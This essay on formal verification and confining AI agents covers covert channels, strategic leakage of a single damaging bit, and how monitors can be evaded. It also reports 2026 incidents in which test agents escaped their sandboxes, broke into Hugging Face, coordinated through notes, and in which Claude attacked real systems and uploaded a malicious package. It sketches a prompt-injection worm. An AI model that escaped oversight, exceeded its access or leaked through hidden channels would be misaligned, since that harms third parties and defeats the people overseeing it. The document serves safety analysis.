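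The developers report no functional defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and more in mature configurations that they had never verified. They are reporting on their own product, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proof made a difference. They also cite independent tests of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof (a compiler translates source code into machine instructions). The testers used about six years of processor time on it and found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

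### The assumptions behind the seL4 proof

In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers list the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

| Assumption | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware |
| The start-up code is correct | About 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its initial state |
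| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Faults, tampering, and use outside the rated operating conditions |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Errors here could change how the kernel itself behaves |
| No device writes directly to memory, or every such device behaves properly | A faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every path by which information can travel (needed only for confidentiality) | Timing, which the model does not include |

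The developers know that the last assumption is false. Their confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the paths in the model. They also admit that part of their reasoning about memory relies on people having identified all the necessary conditions, and the proof checker can't confirm that they have.

They argue that a list like this is an advantage, because reviewers can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is persuasive for 340 lines of assembly, which a specialist can read in a day or two, but less so for the hardware, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and its buyers rarely see the full design.

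Further work can remove some assumptions. *seL4*, an early account of the proof, also had to assume that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors. Other assumptions restrict what the machine can do. Slides by NICTA (2013), the research organisation that developed the kernel, present a confidentiality theorem for 8,830 lines of C that holds only if devices have no direct memory access and send no interrupts. A mail server needs a network card, and most network cards use both. The company would have to extend the proof, accept a slower and more awkward machine, or run a configuration that the theorem does not cover.

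### When the specification omits something

A program can meet its specification and still not do what its owner wants. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post by a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, describes a proof from early 2026 about zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This result is valuable, but a program that simply returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the requirement that compression produce small files has to be stated separately.

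The seL4 developers test even their verified code, because the proof shows only that the code matches the specification. The tests help them find out whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

Some expectations never reach the specification because nobody thinks to mention them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a chemical plant that moved its monitoring into a central control room. The new room gave less control than managers had expected, because experienced operators had been noticing faint smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant. No one had listed this as part of the job. Similarly, the company's staff may know that a certain supplier shares an office with a competitor, but they would not think to write this into a rule about email.

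Shaw also discusses the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a security company sent out a faulty configuration file and 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company had validated its code months earlier but had not checked data, such as the new file, with the same care. A proof about the mail filter could have the same gap if it assumed a well-formed list of approved addresses and an administrator later uploaded a damaged one.

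### When the hardware differs from the model

Researchers disclosed two families of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Both exploit a time-saving technique in which a processor predicts which instructions will come next, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded instructions may already have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the data stays there. An attacker's program can time its own memory reads to work out which data the processor fetched, and from that infer a secret.

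Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on affected processors. Spectre caused other programs to leak their secrets through instructions that the processor ran ahead of time and later discarded. The attacked programs could be free of bugs in the usual sense. Someone might have correctly proved that a program never reads past the end of a list, using a model in which discarded instructions have no effect. The proof would remain valid for that model, but an affected processor would behave differently.

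Ordinary memory use can leak information through timing. If one program's activity pushes another's data out of a shared cache, the second program can detect that its next read is slow. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work towards a proof that an operating system can prevent this. So seventeen years after the first seL4 proof, seL4's confidentiality theorem still does not cover timing. Timing is one covert channel, and such channels matter most when the confined program is itself trying to get information out.

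### When the tools are compromised

In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how to hide an attack in a compiler. He changed a compiler so that it added a secret password when translating the source code of the login program. He then made the compiler insert both changes into any new copy of itself. After that, he could delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler built with the old one would still contain the attack.

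A proof about source code offers no protection against this, because the attack appears only when the code is compiled. The seL4 check on binary code does help, since it compares the compiler's output with what the C code should do, but it requires trust in the verification tools instead. The developers use Isabelle/HOL for most of the proof. Its correctness relies on a small core, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. They acknowledge that the automatic tools for the final step to binary code do not all offer the same level of assurance. They consider an error in the main proof checker very unlikely and advise worried readers to look first at the assumptions about hardware and low-level code.

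### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and other outside services. Three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols the machines use to coordinate, which the proofs covered and which are notoriously hard to get right.

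Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result agrees with the seL4 record and suggests where testers should focus. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools for the boundaries of the verified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. If the company bought a verified mail filter, it should therefore test most carefully the code that unpacks attachments and passes their text to the filter.

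### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby call their three verification tasks *intent* (the specification captures the requirements), *correctness* (the implementation matches the specification) and *innocuity* (anything beyond the requirements does no harm).

The seL4 proof is mainly about correctness. It also establishes innocuity in large part, because it shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. The zlib example is a problem of intent. The CrowdStrike failure and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in connecting code show that proving one component correct does not prove the correctness of the whole system that people run.

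Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers can in principle perform all three tasks with perfect accuracy. They don't extend this claim to validating that the requirements would keep people safe in the real environment, and they regard the assumptions about that environment as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the project. Shaw is more doubtful than they are about intent as well, because people are bad at writing down everything they require. The two views are compatible if Bloomfield and Rushby mean requirements that are already written down in full, but the company is unlikely to have such a document.

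The company can make little progress on any of the three tasks for the language model itself. It has no detailed specification of how the model should answer each question, so it has nothing precise to prove correctness against. To show innocuity, it would have to examine everything the model can do besides answering questions about contracts.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes bringing this kind of assurance to AI by giving each system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

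For the company, the world model would describe who can read each outgoing message and what they could infer from it. The specification might require the chance of an outsider learning a contract price to stay below one in 100,000 per year. The verifier would have to show that the agent and its filter together meet this limit for all the requests and documents the agent might receive.

The strongest guarantee under their definition is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. Engineers who are unsure how the world works can use several world models at once. They should also make the models pessimistic, so that each includes more possible effects than will really occur. The company could do this by assuming that every outside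 recipient passes messages on to the company's competitors. A guarantee under that assumption would also cover the honest suppliers, but the agent could then tell them very little.

Pessimism of this kind makes the proposal more practical than it first sounds, since a model can be inexact if all its errors are on the safe side. But engineers still have to know which errors are safe. Before 2018, the ordinary model of a processor included no pessimistic assumptions about discarded instructions, because few people had considered that they could reveal anything.

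### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Their central point is that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. A proof may be very hard to find but takes little computation to check, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and use a simple checker to decide whether to run the program.

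One proposal would extend proof-carrying code to physical devices. A graphics processor would run only programs that came with a suitable proof, and a DNA synthesiser would make only molecules that had a proof of safety. A terrorist group planning to release a virus would then face a barrier at each stage, from designing the virus to flying the drones that spread it.

They do not expect to prove much about neural networks. They propose that a neural network discover useful knowledge or methods, which AI tools would then rewrite as ordinary code that people can verify. They call this view controversial, with good reason, since nobody has shown how to turn everything a language model has learned into readable code, and a rewritten program might lose the flexibility that made the model useful.

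"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. That may be a sensible working assumption for large, complicated software, but it doesn't show that proof is the only path, because a system can be secure without anyone being able to prove it. The paper also claims that intelligence cannot defeat a proof, but this applies only to the theorem, and an intelligent attacker would go after the assumptions. For example, the paper says it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. If an attacker persuades an employee to reveal a password, the attacker has valid credentials, and the computer still meets its specification.

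### Whether anyone can model the world accurately enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will soon be able to represent the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough to get strong guarantees. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave most of it.

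Biology is harder still. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a whole body for years. The simulation would also need measurements to start from, and mapping about one-millionth of a human brain took researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

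One reply to Dickson is that he has chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. A commenter on his essay points out that the proponents also describe much narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. That requires comparing DNA sequences, not simulating a body. This is a good reply, and it shows that some useful proofs are within reach. But the narrower guarantee would not cover an unlisted pathogen, which is the kind that an advanced AI might design.

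Omohundro has replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of verifying existing ones. Designing for verification works well for locks, chips and filters, but it does not help with human bodies or human readers, because people do not design them. Knowing the basic laws is also not enough if applying them to a human body would take more computing power than anyone will have.

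Dickson also criticises the proponents for wanting guarantees of zero failure when engineers normally settle for estimates. This criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade, without anyone having to simulate every atom of a bridge. But engineers had years of collapses to learn from, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for mistakes in its designers' calculations.

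### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, an AI system's developer would still have to decide what to forbid. Dickson asks how a specification could prohibit misinformation when a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. The developer would also have to predict where a reader might repost the system's answer and who would see it there.

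Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally in general. They suggest defining harm for particular settings, or using several specifications at once, perhaps learned by a system. Several specifications can compensate for each other's mistakes if they omit different things. But if the company's lawyers, engineers and managers all forget about shared calendars, combining their three specifications will not fix the omission.

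Rules about what a system can access are easier to state precisely than rules about the consequences of its actions. The company could state precisely that the agent must never open a network connection, and a proof could show that the kernel enforces this rule. A rule that the agent must never help a competitor is closer to what the company cares about, but whether the agent obeys it depends on people and events that no one in the company can see.

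### Whether a proof belongs to the machine in front of us

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer may be unable to tell whether a proof applies to the product. A supplier could send the buyer a valid proof about one chatbot and then connect the buyer to a different one. For a physical machine, the buyer would also have to check the wiring, the chips and the factory, and keep checking them.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that secure hardware will solve this by enforcing the rules itself. Ammann treats it as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for a UK research programme. She mentions several existing techniques that might help, including cryptographic methods for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it, but says they need further work. The company could avoid part of the problem by running the filter and the kernel on its own machines, where it can at least confirm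 which version is installed.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network directly, typically that a small change to an input will not change the answer. For a network f that sorts inputs into classes, an input x and a distance ε, the verifier tries to prove that f gives the same class to every input within ε of x. If x is a photograph of a stop sign, a proof would rule out every attack that alters each pixel by no more than ε.

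Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and otherwise output zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can check. But a network with n such units has up to 2^n patterns to check. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method may need exponential time in the worst case. Its method still verified properties of networks with 300 units from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Later tools rule out many patterns at once by calculating limits on each unit's output. They can handle much larger networks, but mostly for the same narrow kind of claim.

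The company's problem is much harder than the stop sign problem. A language model is far larger than those aircraft networks, and there is no formula for "this reply reveals a contract term" that a verifier could check against the model's output. Proving that a reply stays the same when a few characters of the request change would not show that the reply was harmless.

Ammann accepts that a direct proof may not be feasible even for a neural network that controls a power grid. She favours training a second mathematical object, a *neural certificate*, whose existence implies that the network is safe. Engineers have long used a simpler version called a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number to every state of a system, and if the number always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. Suitable functions are hard to find, so AI searches for them and a small trusted program checks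 the result. The method needs a mathematical model of the grid, which engineers have in some form, but nobody has a comparable model of the company's suppliers and what they might infer from an email.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far is the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and ARIA funds with £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions. The organisers hoped that success would help build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

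In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He therefore saw much less value in a dedicated team and thought the programme would more likely than not select none. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

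ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Since September 2026 it has also accepted proposals for further security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system, which is sensible because verified systems have often failed at their boundaries. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so there are few results to judge yet.

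ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its main reason for the change of direction, so the change does not show that the original plan was impossible. It moves the programme towards the kind of target on which proofs already have a good record. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. The main obstacle then was the labour of writing proofs, and the zlib result suggests that AI is beginning to reduce that labour.

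Cheaper proofs would not remove the problems of modelling and specification that Dickson describes. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit. The company may soon be able to afford a verified kernel and a verified filter, which would block many of the ways an agent could bypass its controls. Staff would still have to decide what the filter should count as a disclosure.

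## Keeping an untrusted program confined

A verified kernel can stop the agent from altering the mail filter or opening its own network connection. But the agent still has to read the contracts and write to suppliers, and a program that has access to a secret and any way of affecting the outside world may be able to leak the secret. Computer scientists use the term "confinement" for preventing a running program from passing information or effects to anyone not authorised to receive them.

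### The customer, the service and the bill

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on her private data, perhaps to calculate her taxes. The program's owner has to receive a bill so that he can be paid, but he is not entitled to see the data. The customer can deny the service access to her other files, but she can't withhold the data it needs to do the job.

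Lampson pointed out that when a service does its job badly, the customer can use its wrong answers as evidence when she asks for her money back. A service that leaks data generally leaves no sign. Similarly, the company's staff will eventually notice if the agent misreads a contract, but they may never learn that it disclosed one.

Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program so that it could not leak data, even if confinement might stop it from working. He listed the ways he could think of for data to get out. The service could keep the data in memory until its owner next used it, save the data in a file that the owner can read, or send him a message. It could also hide information in the bill. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible amounts, so the bill can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill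 could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

The service could even signal by making the computer busier or less busy, which another program could detect from changes in its own speed. Lampson introduced the term "covert channel" for paths like this, which nobody intended to carry information. Engineers now use the term more broadly, for any path that carries information without being designed or permitted to.

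### Why the customer has to find every channel

An untrusted program can leak data through a single open channel, even a very faint one. Lampson noted that information theory provides ways to send a message reliably through a noisy channel however small the sender's effect on it, provided the effect is not zero. A smaller effect means the message takes longer to send.

The simplest safe rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because a program depends on the operating system even to read a file or get processor time. His next rule was that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. The operating system can't be confined this way, so the customer has to trust it, and its builders have to identify and block every channel through it.

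Lampson believed the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite. He doubted there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated his own list as complete. The company would have to make a similar list for its agent, starting with the text of emails and shared calendars, then adding the names of attachments, the time each message goes out, and which supplier gets an answer first. If the company overlooks even one channel, a program that is trying to leak information will use it.

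### What it costs to close a channel

Lampson proposed closing the remaining channels by letting the customer decide everything the service puts into them, which he called masking. The customer even writes her own bill, much as a business does when it sends a purchase order. The buyer works out the price from the seller's published terms, and the seller can refuse the order. For a channel such as the load on the machine, the operating system has to make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

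The company could mask its agent's email by having an employee write every message to a supplier and choose when to send it. The agent would then only advise staff, so the company would lose most of the labour savings it had hoped for.

Full enforcement can take substantial resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative: limiting how much information a channel can carry. If the agent may answer suppliers only with one of eight standard replies, each choice conveys at most 3 bits. An outsider who sees all 2,000 messages the agent sends in a day could then receive at most 6,000 bits from the choice of replies, or about 750 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a contract clause. An outsider who receives only ten of the messages gets at most 30 bits this way. But a supplier with an unusual question no longer gets a useful answer,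 and cutting the eight replies to four would make the service worse for everyone while lowering the limit by only one bit per message.

Commercial pressure favours giving agents more access as they become more useful. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier they would have rejected giving the company's Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. They now grant that access routinely and say the company's developers are more productive as a result. They also acknowledge that the damage a failure could do, which they call the "blast radius", grows with the access.

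### A definition that does not need a list

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a way to define confinement without listing channels. Their property, noninterference, holds between two groups of users if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

To state it exactly, let w be any sequence of actions by everyone who uses the system, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with all of the first group's actions deleted. The system has the property if, for every possible w,

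what the second group sees after w = what the second group sees after purge(w).

Noninterference means that nothing one group of users does affects what a second group can observe. A proof must cover everything the second group can observe, but the prover does not have to imagine each trick the first group might try. The seL4 confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference, but it does not cover timing.

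Strict noninterference would also prevent the company's agent from doing its job. If the agent is the first group and the suppliers are the second, the suppliers must see exactly what they would see if the agent had never acted, so it can't email them at all. Engineers therefore use weaker versions that allow information to flow through a designated, trusted component, which in this case would be the mail filter. A proof could then show that nothing from the agent reaches a supplier except through the filter.

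### How much leakage the 1985 criteria accepted

The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria required developers to search for covert channels in systems rated B2 or higher. Their guidance treated a rate of 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the Department did not think it appropriate to call a system secure if it leaked information as fast as a common device could print it. Channels below 1 bit per second were considered acceptable in most settings. The guidance also called for systems to be able to record, where possible, the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

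The Department set these thresholds as a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too. They work best against someone stealing documents in bulk. At 1 bit per second, a program could leak about 10,800 characters in a day, which is several pages of a contract but only a small part of a large archive. The thresholds protect short secrets less well, since a program leaking at the same rate could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than five minutes, and anyone with the key could then read everything it protects.

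### When one bit is enough

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that even with a correct limit on leaked information, we may know little about the harm. His argument concerns strategic programs, meaning those that can reason about what a message will lead its recipient to do.

Suppose the company wants to buy a machine, and a file in the agent's folder records the most the company will pay, which is either $9 million or $10 million. The supplier considers the two equally likely. Asking for $10 million gives it only a 50% chance of a sale, which is worth $5 million on average, so it asks for $9 million and a certain sale. Now suppose the agent can send the supplier one bit, which is enough to reveal the limit. When the limit is $10 million, the supplier asks for $10 million and the company pays $1 million more. Averaged over both possibilities,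 that bit costs the company $500,000.

Suppose also that the folder contains 400 pages of about 2,000 characters each, or 6.4 million bits, and the company has proved that no more than one bit can escape per day. Sending the whole folder would take a program more than 17,000 years. The proof is correct, but the supplier gets the one bit it needs on the first day.

If a single bit in the folder recorded the buyer's price limit, a program that leaked one bit at random would have a 1 in 6.4 million chance of leaking that one, and the expected loss would be about eight cents. A strategic program can choose the bit that matters. It also needs no extra messages to explain which question the bit answers, provided that both sides already regard one question as the obvious one. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. A buyer's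 price limit would stand out to any supplier.

Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that this is merely data compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook. He accepts the description but thinks it overlooks the problem. The older theory already allowed for any code, and its limits on how much information can leak still hold. The mistake is to assume that the sender will not use its limited capacity to leak the most damaging fact. That assumption was safe for an ordinary program, which is no more likely to leak a credit score than a random piece of the record.

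He therefore argues that engineers may infer a limit on harm from a limit on leakage only if they also establish at least one of these conditions:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, that is, the receiver's uncertainty about it measured in bits.

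The company could probably show that a simple program for adding up invoices is not strategic, but it could not show this for an agent built on a language model. It would also struggle to show that the agent and a supplier lack shared knowledge, since both have access to general information about business. The capacity condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on leaking a lot of data. A competitor would gain little from 30 bits of a list of 50,000 customers. The condition is much harder to meet if the answer to one yes-or-no question is enough to cause harm, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

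As worded, the capacity condition is too weak. Suppose the supplier receives a signal about the price limit that is right 95 per cent of the time. It carries about 0.71 bits, less than the one bit of uncertainty, so the condition holds. But a supplier told that the limit is $10 million would still ask for $10 million, because a 95 per cent chance of getting it is worth $9.5 million. Schroeder de Witt writes elsewhere in the note that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, and engineers should use that requirement instead.

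The argument also requires a receiver who is looking for the signal. An honest supplier that reads the agent's emails only for their ordinary meaning would learn nothing from a hidden bit. The company can't count on every supplier being honest, but it can reduce what a dishonest one would gain. It could keep price limits out of the agent's folder, or take sealed bids from several suppliers so that knowing the limit is less useful. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems to limit harm in this way even when nobody can guarantee confinement.

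### Whether capability favours the confined side

Schroeder de Witt expects better AI to help the agent more than it helps the company's monitor. He argues that a more capable monitor mainly gets better at reading messages, testing agents and reducing capacity, and that agents can counter all three. They can obscure their meaning, verify that a message comes from a real partner and not an investigator posing as one, and use whatever capacity is left for the most harmful fact. The abilities that make agents worth buying, such as planning and writing software, also help them coordinate.

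This argument is based on principle rather than measurements, and it leaves out much of what a capable defender can do. The results he cites about undetectable messages apply to monitors that only watch the channel. The company can also delay messages, rewrite them, or replace them with standard forms, although this won't stop a secret encoded in the choice between yes and no.

More importantly, capability can help a defender remove a channel, which Schroeder de Witt agrees would solve the problem. In his version of Lampson's story, the customer can't generate her own bill because the billing program is too expensive to rewrite or too legally awkward to share. AI that makes software cheaper to rewrite and verify would reduce the expense but not the legal difficulty. His claim is therefore plausible for a company that relies on watching its agent, but he has not established it for one that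 can redesign the system around the agent. Even that company would have to keep the emails to suppliers, because it needs that channel for its work.

### Why good designs fail in use

So far we have assumed that people build and run the system as its designers intended. Ross Anderson questioned that assumption in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a study of how criminals stole money through cash machines. He found that most frauds came from mistakes in implementation and management, whereas designers of bank security had worried mainly about experts breaking the codes. Some bank clerks issued extra cards on customers' accounts, and some thieves watched people enter their PINs and then picked up discarded receipts that showed the account numbers.

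He also explained why designers had not corrected their assumptions about the threat. When an aircraft crashes, investigators publish what went wrong and other engineers learn from it. Banks and government agencies kept their failures secret, so the people who built security systems rarely found out how those systems failed. In 2026, AI companies published several accounts of failed confinement, which allow a similar comparison between design and practice.

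### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the safeguards included in the versions customers use. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch the software packages they needed from an internal service that could reach the internet.

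The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents were looking for answers to the test and thought Hugging Face might have them. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed, along with further flaws, to run commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of a single worker, they had administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

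The mistake was to assume that an agent with no direct connection is isolated. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct connections is not enough when an agent can reach shared services that provide an indirect path. Lampson's 1973 rule covers this case, because the confined agents could call the package service, an untrusted program that nobody had confined.

Agents in separate sandboxes left notes for one another in the package service, although OpenAI had also assumed that they would work separately. Other agents found the notes and joined in. This supports Schroeder de Witt's view that similar agents may share enough to coordinate without a prior arrangement, although the messages were mostly readable, unlike the hidden signalling that worries him. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes some agents that recognised the activity as unethical and refused to take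 part.

The other failed assumption was that someone would act on a warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the security team found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. The team took the service offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation only after another alert on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

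OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring, so the monitors it had in July might have done less well.

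### The September incident

Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet from its sandbox. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

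The agent had used a routine network service to reach a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI seems to have wrongly assumed that its controls on that service prevented conversations through it. The path was different in July, but the mistake was similar, because in both cases the agent had access to something for a limited purpose and found another use for it.

Staff may not have broken the new rule despite the length of the run, because the rule covers only the most severe alerts and counts from the moment someone receives the page. But a control measure that relies on people works only if they respond fast enough. Two and a half hours is about a fifth of the time the agents needed in July to spread from one worker through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the wait for a person but depend on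 accurate alerts.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found three incidents across six runs (company report, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests.

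Claude treated the real organisations it found as part of the exercise and got into their systems with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. It targeted one company because the company's name happened to match the fictional one in the test. In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Automated scanners removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

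The failed assumption here was that the test environment was offline. Trying to open an outside web page from inside it would probably have revealed the mistake. The agents did not break through any barrier, so the incidents are not evidence of how strong a properly closed sandbox would be. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which agents escape, because the figure depends on how many of the tests had an open connection and gave the agent a reason to use it.

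In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer security professor James Mickens praises both companies for publishing reports and finds their explanations plausible, but notes that the public can't fully verify them. OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigate how the agents behaved. That is more openness than Anderson found among the banks, but less than in an air accident investigation, where the airline doesn't decide what to hand over.

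### Green's assessment

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers what the incidents mean for agents outside the laboratory. He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's response, writing that its security team repaired the package service in early July but did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. He thinks the known incidents may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

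The agents left notes for one another on a service they all read from, so a sandbox around each agent did not stop one agent's words from changing what another did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green asks us to imagine email, chat and shared documents in place of that service, and people's personal agents in place of the sandboxed test runs. He argues that we would then have everything needed for a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself from one system to the next. Instructions hidden in a message would take over the agent that reads it, and that agent would send them on to others. He adds that researchers have shown models passing on such instructions, but that nobody has yet seen a worm like this in the wild.

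The company should take this seriously because its agent reads email from suppliers, some of which will have agents of their own. Even with an excellent sandbox, the company could be exposed, because reading that email is part of the agent's job.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, draws a more alarming conclusion in lectures from late 2026. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. This claim is about what agents might try to do, and it leaves open whether a better sandbox would have stopped them.

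### Whether the sandboxes were simply poor

Several security specialists reply that the incidents are stronger evidence of flaws in these particular sandboxes than of limits to confinement in general. The researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable software around it. He thinks the escape surprises people only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder than they were. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder, a software vendor, similarly expects that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He complains that buyers have had no good way to tell strong sandboxes from weak ones.

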